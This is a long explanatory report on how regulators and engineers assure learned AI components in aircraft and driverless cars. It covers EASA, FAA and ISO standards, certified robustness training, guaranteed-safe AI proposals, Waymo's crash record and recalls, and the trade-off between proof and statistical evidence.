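To verify a trained model, EASA asks for performance measurements on independent data, evidence that small changes in the input don't disrupt the output, and a quantified bound on how much worse the model may do on new data. The bound is the hardest to provide, because theoretical bounds need far too many examples and fresh test data help only if the tolerable error rate is fairly high. One of the sign reader's networks achieved an average precision of 100% on its test images, but that score doesn't bound how much worse it may do on new ones.

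**Implementation.** The copy on the aircraft must behave like the trained model, and a change of hardware requires a new analysis of which evidence still holds. Compilers can complicate this. In *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator*, Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues (2025) explain that a widely used machine learning compiler transforms a network so many times that engineers have trouble tracing the result. They wrote a simpler compiler that saves the output of each step, and have used it to run a small image network on simulated hardware. The sign reader's developers left out the implementation stage because they considered it close to ordinary software work.

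To reach Level C, they ran two networks at once. Different people built them, with different designs and programming languages, and trained them on images from different simulators. A monitor passes on the first network's answer only if both networks name the same sign and the boxes they draw around it overlap enough. The measure of overlap is

area inside both boxes / area inside either box

and has to reach 0.32. This is a loose test, since two equal boxes offset by half their width score 0.33. The developers chose the threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. With this arrangement, they argue, each network needs to meet only Level D.

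They analysed 23 objectives that Level C adds or that their method needed. They met 14 directly and four by testing the trained model instead of the final code. They count the other five as justified by the two-network design, although their table lists this reason for only four. Those four concern tracing the design to the requirements, identifying behaviour that the design adds, and two kinds of test coverage. In ordinary software, these are the checks most likely to reveal unintended behaviour. The monitor can detect such behaviour only when the two networks' outputs differ. If both networks miss a holding-position sign, their outputs match and the crew gets no warning.

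According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA doesn't let developers lower the assurance level of a learned component simply because it is part of a larger system. Using two redundant networks is a better reason to lower it, but the argument depends on the networks making different mistakes. Level C is still the highest level for which researchers have shown that a learned component can be compatible with the conventional process, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. This analysis comes from researchers, not an authority, and EASA might not accept it.

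### What Europe has published so far

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes the proposal as preparation for requirements on AI assistance (Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2). The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled ones. It leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

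EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply these general standards to particular areas of aviation. As of 10 September 2026, EASA had not yet issued it, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses.

EASA's guidance is further ahead than its rules. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of its concept paper (EASA, 2026), which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems based on explicit logic or knowledge) and Level 3 automation. Level 3 includes operations with a remote human or no human. Consultation on the proposal ended on 12 August. In the second issue, from 2024, EASA said its objectives were usable but not yet "definitive or detailed guidance".

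EASA can still approve individual systems by writing special conditions for them. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* quotes EASA's AI programme manager as saying that an AI-based traffic detection system could be certified early in 2026. The briefing, dated June 2026, does not report whether this happened.

Manufacturers also want a technical standard that both EASA and its US counterpart, the FAA, accept, as both do with DO-178C. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the US and EUROCAE in Europe, have been working on such a standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, since 2019. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, they were aiming to publish in June 2026, according to their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The standard is still a draft, and its target date is now 31 December 2026, according to the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

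The first edition will cover only models trained by supervised learning that don't change in service, and only up to Level C. It excludes information security and human factors, and leaves reinforcement learning to a later edition. EUROCAE's preparatory report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027. The learned controllers that flew the X-62A would therefore have no agreed route to civil approval, even with an excellent safety record.

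### The AI Act and aviation law

NPA 2025-07 responds to the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for "high-risk" systems on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to the Act and the EU's main aviation law. The final version entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

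These dates are not direct deadlines for aircraft or cars, because the Act leaves approval in both industries to existing laws. It requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it makes new rules under those laws (Article 108 for aviation). An aircraft manufacturer will therefore meet the requirements mostly through EASA's rules, which is one reason EASA is worried about the delays to ED-324.

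### The FAA's approach

The FAA has started with individual applications and intends to write general rules later. In its 2024 roadmap, it tells developers to use existing processes unless these are clearly inadequate, and to begin with less critical functions. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service, and for now it will approve only learned AI. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility must stay with its designers.

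Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, took a neural network that suggests efficient cruising altitudes to pilots through this process. The network replaces an algorithm that needed much more computation. Collins chose this application partly because a bad suggestion would do little harm, which put the network at Level D. The company described the network's intended operating conditions, training data and test results. The FAA then agreed on what evidence would show compliance and recorded this in an issue paper, a document for questions that existing rules don't settle. Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that the network had to meet all the requirements for Level D.

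The FAA is concerned that ED-324 concentrates on the development process instead of the model that will fly. It wants applicants to set requirements for the model's properties and show that the model meets them. These properties include expected error, statistical confidence in the output, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain. Applicants must also show that the data cover the whole range of valid inputs.

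If the FAA and EASA ask for different evidence, manufacturers may have to certify the same network twice. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the agencies said their leaders would regularly review work on certification routes and flight deck automation.

### Standards for road vehicles

The car industry has several overlapping standards because the first, ISO 26262, covers only hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. It grades each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent it. The grade is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, where D is the strictest (the reverse of aviation's letters). In a driverless car, a hazard usually cannot get a lower grade on the grounds that a driver could step in.

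ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, every chip and line of code in the detector that ignored a skateboard may have been working as designed. Developers following the standard search for such situations, reduce the risk from those they find, and show that the risk from those they haven't found is acceptably low, but the standard cannot provide a way to count situations nobody has thought of.

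ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies both ideas to AI. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Developers who follow this one have to explain how they derived the safety requirements for a learned component, whether the data suit those requirements and how they will monitor the component in service. In the skateboard example, they would have to explain why their data contained so few fast-moving pedestrians.

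UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle. It lists topics that the argument must address, including maintenance, other road users and misuse, and requires an independent assessment. It doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular tests, so it can cover new designs, but two developers can submit very different evidence and both comply. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a similar approach for US military AI, in which developers support structured claims with evidence.

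### Approval before sale, or recall afterwards

These standards describe good practice, but governments decide which cars may be sold. In Europe, Japan and many other places, an authority or its appointed test service approves a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. It first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and a model of a competent, careful human driver helps to define "preventable". The authority examines the manufacturer's safety analysis and tests the car on a track and on the road.

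The UN forum for vehicle rules scheduled a June 2026 vote on a much broader regulation covering automated driving in general. The draft combines an audit of the manufacturer's safety management with a safety case, tests, and monitoring after sale. Regulators would struggle to write a fixed list of tests for every place a driverless car might go, so the safety case matters more than in traditional vehicle approval.

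In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which cover features such as brakes and lights but include no test of how well a driverless car drives. The federal regulator does not approve cars in advance, but it can order a recall if a safety defect appears later. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless services.

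In December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards at an odd angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted the pickup's path. Nobody was hurt. Waymo corrected the software and then recalled 444 vehicles, which meant installing an update. A test programme could easily have left out this situation, but once it had happened, Waymo could correct every car quickly.

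Recalls work less well for rare, deadly faults. A defect that raised a car's death rate to twice the human rate used by Kalra and Paddock would cause about one additional death per 92 million miles. A small fleet could drive for years before anyone noticed the pattern. Approval before sale may prevent such deaths, but only if the authority's evidence can reveal the defect.

### Can process evidence stand in for proof?

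Defenders of process evidence can point out that aviation already depends on it. Nobody has proved all the software on an airliner correct, and Butler and Finelli showed that testing can't demonstrate the failure rates required at Level A. Authorities accept the software because developers followed a demanding process, and the safety record of airliners suggests that this works. A pedestrian detector also has no complete specification to prove it against. A safety case can include proofs about the parts of a system that have one, along with other evidence about sensors, maintenance and human behaviour, which a proof about a network doesn't cover.

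The main objection is that this safety record comes from software that people wrote and others could review, whereas a network's developers can complete every document without anyone knowing what the network will do in an untested situation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* argues that statistical testing alone can't meet EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests can establish that a network is correct across a large input space.

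One weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want the system approved. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the dangers behind the fire. An independent assessor can challenge such an assumption, but the Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser and the dangers were still missed.

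EASA probably demands less than *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* suggests. The paper's abstract says EASA's guidelines require outputs to be 100% correct, but its introduction says the proposed method exceeds EASA's requirements. The second statement fits better with EASA's request for a quantified bound, since a bound allows for some errors.

Whether testing is enough depends on the assurance level. Showing with 95% confidence that a function meets the Level C limit of 10⁻⁵ failures per hour takes about 300,000 hours of realistic testing without a failure. A hundred simulators could do this in about four months if they were accurate enough, but they would need more than 3,000 years for the Level A limit. Testing can therefore make up for some of the weakness of process evidence at Level C but mostly can't at Levels A and B, which is a good reason for EASA and ED-324 to stop at Level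 C for now.

A safety case and a proof can also support each other. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes earlier work on a safety case for a version of ACAS Xu that combines a network with stored corrections. The original table serves as the specification, and the main evidence is that the combined system gives the same advisories as the table, which is much stronger evidence than a record of careful training. But the safety case also needs separate evidence that the table's advisories are safe, and Boniol and colleagues found that some of the tables fail properties researchers had expected them to satisfy.

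## What is gained and lost by demanding proof

An authority that accepts only what it can check may keep out a system that is safer than the one in use, because performance, safety and demonstrable safety are separate quantities. Performance is how well a system does its job, such as how many passengers a driverless taxi carries. Safety is how rarely it causes harm, expressed as a true failure rate λ that nobody knows exactly. Demonstrable safety is the lowest upper limit U on λ that the evidence supports. A parked car, for example, is demonstrably very safe but has no performance.

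### How a safer system can have weaker evidence

Suppose a fleet has driven 300 million miles without a certain kind of failure. Its owner can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100 million miles. Engineers then use simulation to find a defect, and correcting it halves the true failure rate. This makes the cars safer, but the 300 million miles don't count as evidence for the new version. After the new version's first million miles without such a failure, the owner can claim with the same confidence only that the rate is below one in 330,000 miles, a limit 300 times as high as before.

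Added complexity can make a system safer but harder to verify. A car that brakes hard for any object ahead is fairly easy to analyse, but it will brake for plastic bags and risk being hit from behind. If it could tell a bag from a child, it might crash less often, but its safety would then depend on a learned component that nobody can fully specify.

λ and U can also fall together. Simple designs leave less room for mistakes, and engineers who attempt a proof often find real faults.

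### ACAS X against TCAS

Unlike the rules that TCAS follows, the tables behind ACAS X are far too large for people to read. In the random simulations that Lee and colleagues report, ACAS X still had 17 to 54% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS across three sets of encounters, and it issued roughly half as many alerts. If 100 near mid-air collisions happen with TCAS for every 1,000 that would happen without it, which is about the most that the FAA's figures allow, ACAS X would reduce that 100 to between 46 and 83.

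Fewer alerts mean better performance. This will matter more in the future, since Lee and colleagues expect TCAS to produce dramatically more nuisance alerts as air traffic gets denser. The more complex system therefore did better on both performance and safety, at least in simulation. A regulator who approved only logic that reviewers can follow line by line would have kept the system that had more simulated collisions.

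Engineers can still gather evidence about ACAS X because its tables are finite. A computer can check every entry, as Boniol and colleagues did for ACAS Xu.

### What certified training costs

For image networks, researchers can measure more directly what is lost by demanding proof, by training the same design with and without the aim of making its robustness provable. A standard benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. The network must be proved locally robust to changes of up to ε in each colour value, and its label must also be correct. With ε = 2/255, each value can change by up to two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

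Training for robustness means reducing the worst loss (a measure of error) over all the allowed changes. Computing that worst loss exactly takes too long, so researchers work with limits on either side of it:

loss on an attacked image ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss from interval bounds

Adversarial training uses the left side by searching for a damaging change to each image and training the network on the result. This produces networks that resist attacks, but verifiers can prove almost nothing about them. Certified training uses the right side by training the network on the worst combination of output scores that interval bound propagation allows. The resulting networks are much easier to verify but make more mistakes on unaltered images. Because interval bounds treat neurons as independent, this training penalises a network whose neurons have effects that cancel out, even if its true output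 barely changes.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, combined the two:

(1 − α) × adversarial term + α × interval term

The adversarial term uses a "teacher", a network of the same design that has already had adversarial training. On each attacked image, the new network, or "student", learns to match the class probabilities the teacher gives for the original image. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10.

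| Allowed change | Network | Correct on ordinary images | Still correct under attack | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | About 0% |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | About 0% |
| 8/255 | Student | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The zeros are extrapolated from the first ten images. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each and failed to prove robustness on any of them. Elsewhere, Melis and colleagues give the 8/255 teacher's ordinary accuracy as 79.0%, which would make the student's loss even larger.

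The proved share is a lower limit on a network's true robustness, and the share still correct under attack is an upper limit, because a stronger attack might succeed more often. For the smaller change, the student's true robustness lies between 65.1 and 68.4%, and the teacher's between about 0 and 72.4%. The teacher is probably more robust, since it did better under attack, but nobody can show it. Here λ and U have moved in opposite directions.

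The student also mislabels 21% of ordinary images, compared with the teacher's 11%. In a pedestrian detector, that would be a bad trade unless tiny pixel changes caused a large share of the accidents.

Part of this loss comes from immature methods. Training on interval bounds alone gives 67.5% ordinary accuracy and 56.0% proved accuracy for the smaller change, so the newer method improved both. Tuning matters too. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), better settings for one existing method raised ordinary accuracy from 30.6% to 42.1% and proved accuracy from 21.0% to 27.4%, apparently on TinyImageNet, a harder benchmark. The paper compares methods across the full range of trade-offs between ordinary and proved accuracy, because a single pair of figures may only reflect the choice of α.

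For the larger change, a network with a specialised design reached 40.4% proved accuracy and 54.8% ordinary accuracy, both higher than the student's. But it too is far less accurate than the teacher on ordinary images, and every method in the comparison loses substantial accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Modular and end-to-end driving

A modular driving system has separate parts for perceiving the road, predicting what other road users will do and planning a path. An end-to-end system uses one network to turn sensor data into driving commands. Evidence should be easier to gather for a modular system, because engineers can test each part against its own requirements.

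The evidence may still show that a system is unsafe, even when its design makes faults easy to diagnose. *TeraSim* tested the planning module of Autoware Universe, an open-source modular system, by giving it the true positions of all surrounding objects and the state of the traffic lights, so perception errors can't explain the crashes. Over about 6,000 simulated drives, the car crashed once every 240 miles, which *TeraSim* estimates is about 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. An end-to-end system would not have allowed such a clear diagnosis.

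Direct comparisons of the two designs are scarce. In Lambertenghi and colleagues' small-car experiments, each design did better in one setting, and the runs were too few to rank them. Matched crash rates for full-size cars would be far more useful, but none seem to be public.

### Guarantees relative to a world model

Some researchers want to make proof, or something close to it, a condition of deployment. Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to provide a quantitative safety guarantee. It has three components:

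- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification within the model

This is the φ–ψ theorem with φ written out as an explicit model. The guarantee can be absolute, an upper limit on the probability of violating the specification, or an estimate that converges to such a limit with more computation.

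Skalse and colleagues mainly argue that testing always relies on strong assumptions, especially that the test inputs resemble those in service. If a car drives a million miles without needing help, its failure rate is probably below about one in a million miles, but that estimate may not hold if human drivers become more aggressive around driverless cars as they get used to them. They also compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the rate later fell below 0.4% per decade, which they attribute to better theory. The comparison favours their view somewhat, because loads on a bridge are much easier to model than people on a street.

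Critics reply that nobody can build an adequate world model, or write an adequate specification, for an open environment. Skalse and colleagues concede part of this. They doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate, and they note that even perfect knowledge of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells. They grade world models from Level 0, which means no world model, to Level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world and needs no model. A trained black-box simulator, of the kind driverless-car developers use, is only at Level 1.

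One way to handle human behaviour is to model a set of actions each person might take, without predicting which they will choose, and have the verifier show that the system is safe for all of them. The set has to be large enough to be realistic, but a larger set makes the system more cautious.

A car following another at 20 m/s illustrates what is lost by demanding proof. As in the earlier braking example, its brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond and then slow it at 5 m/s². The table shows the gap the car needs for a proof that it will never hit the one ahead, and how many cars could pass along the lane if all were five metres long and kept that gap.

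| What the model allows the car ahead to do | Gap needed | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at up to 5 m/s² | 10 metres | 4,800 |
| Brake at up to 8 m/s² | 25 metres | 2,400 |
| Stop instantly, as in a crash | 50 metres | 1,300 |

If the model allows an oncoming car to swerve across at the last moment, no gap is large enough to prevent a crash, as Lee and colleagues describe. To prove that a car is safe on a two-way road, someone must exclude that behaviour from the model, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

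The critics are therefore right about a complete guarantee for city driving, at least for now. But their objection is much weaker where others can do less, since an aircraft can turn only so fast and a warehouse can keep people out. Even on a street, it is useful to guarantee that a car will never hit the one ahead as long as the one ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s². Engineers can check the assumption against recorded braking, and Skalse and colleagues want such assumptions to be open to audit or monitoring while the system runs.

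### What operating records show

Another view is that the best evidence comes from driving on real roads. An operating record does not depend on a world model, and it reflects the effects of worn sensors, erratic drivers and other conditions that a modeller might forget. Waymo's is the largest detailed public record of driverless operation.

The latest peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Kusano and others published it in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo has since applied the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The counts in the table follow from the reductions Waymo reports. The confidence intervals are calculated from those counts and treat the human rate as exact.

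| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

These intervals reflect only chance, and the choice of benchmark could matter more. Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. It also adjusted for where in each city its cars drive, but could not adjust for the time of day. The benchmark includes drunk and tired drivers, and Waymo can't calculate a rate for sober drivers alone because nobody records how many miles drunk people drive.

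Waymo's cars are also newer than average. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with only the latest human-driven models, so the age of Waymo's cars explains little of the difference.

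Most of this research involves Waymo itself, so an independent result is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, counting only crashes people would typically report to the police. It also reports 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure.

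The 68% reduction is based on 64 crashes, which gives an interval of roughly 59 to 75%. It also depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes a person would report. If they had counted twice as many of Waymo's crashes, the reduction would have been 36%. Results by city ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over the same distance. Some types of crash are also too rare to judge. Waymo's cars were in nine head-on collisions in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13, but the difference is not statistically significant.

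The record also combines many versions of the software, and it covers only the conditions in which the cars have driven. None of the five areas in the comparison gets much snow. The comparison also leaves out freeways, so it did not reveal the fault for which Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June 2026. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) reports that the recalled cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways, which had happened at least 13 times.

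### A flooded road in San Antonio

An earlier recall shows more clearly what testing can miss. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed down at a flooded stretch of 40 mph road but drove in, and the water swept it into a creek. Crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Another empty Waymo car had needed rescuing from high water in the same city 16 days before.

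Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that, according to regulators, the cars might detect standing water on faster roads and slow down without stopping. The fault was therefore apparently not in perception. Waymo's tests before release had either not included this situation or accepted the car's response. By then, its cars had driven over 200 million miles.

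The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and regulators estimated that all of them had the defect. Cars running the same software can all make the same mistake, whereas human drivers make different ones. A single storm could therefore have put many cars in danger at once, which an average crash rate from dry months would not have predicted. The injury figures also exclude the San Antonio incident because nobody was hurt.

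Waymo responded by restricting where its cars drive in bad weather and temporarily stopping its service in San Antonio. Until it had a better fix, it gave up some performance to regain safety.

### Choosing between a proof and a better estimate

Suppose an authority can approve one of two systems. All the numbers in this example are invented. System A has been proved to fail at most 10⁻⁵ times per hour. System B has an estimated failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, but there is a 0.1% chance that the tests missed something serious and the true rate is 10⁻³. The chosen system will run for 100 million hours a year.

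| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures a year if the evidence is right | At most 1,000 | 100 |
| Failures a year if the tests missed something | – | 100,000 |
| Expected failures a year | At most 1,000 | 200 |
| Worst case | 1,000 | 100,000 |

An authority that minimises expected harm chooses B, unless it has reason to think that A's true rate is far below its bound, while one that minimises the worst case chooses A. If the chance of a missed problem is above about 0.9%, B's expected failures exceed 1,000 a year, and A becomes the better choice under both rules, assuming A's true rate is at its bound. But engineers can rarely tell a 0.1% chance of a missed problem from a 1% chance.

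The worst-case rule also has a weakness, because it treats A's proof as certain. If an assumption behind the proof is false, A might also fail at a rate of 10⁻³. Both systems then have a worst case of 100,000 failures, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. With a 1% chance of a false assumption, A's expected failures could reach about 2,000 a year, ten times B's.

The comparison also has to include the failures people cause when they drive themselves. Suppose human drivers would cause 2,000 failures in the same 100 million hours, and A is so cautious that it can handle only 30% of trips. People drive the rest themselves, so the total with A could be as high as 300 + 1,400 = 1,700, compared with an expected 200 for B. Waiting a year for a proof about B would lead to about 1,800 additional failures on average. Waymo, which has a commercial interest in the question, cites a RAND study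 that found that deploying cars slightly safer than human drivers early could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

An authority can sometimes avoid the choice by starting with a small trial of B. If B's true rate were 10⁻³, 3,000 hours of operation would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. A short trial could rule out the worst possibility long before anyone could confirm the rate of 10⁻⁶. But this works only if the failures are spread fairly evenly over time. A trial in dry weather will not reveal failures that all come with the first flood.
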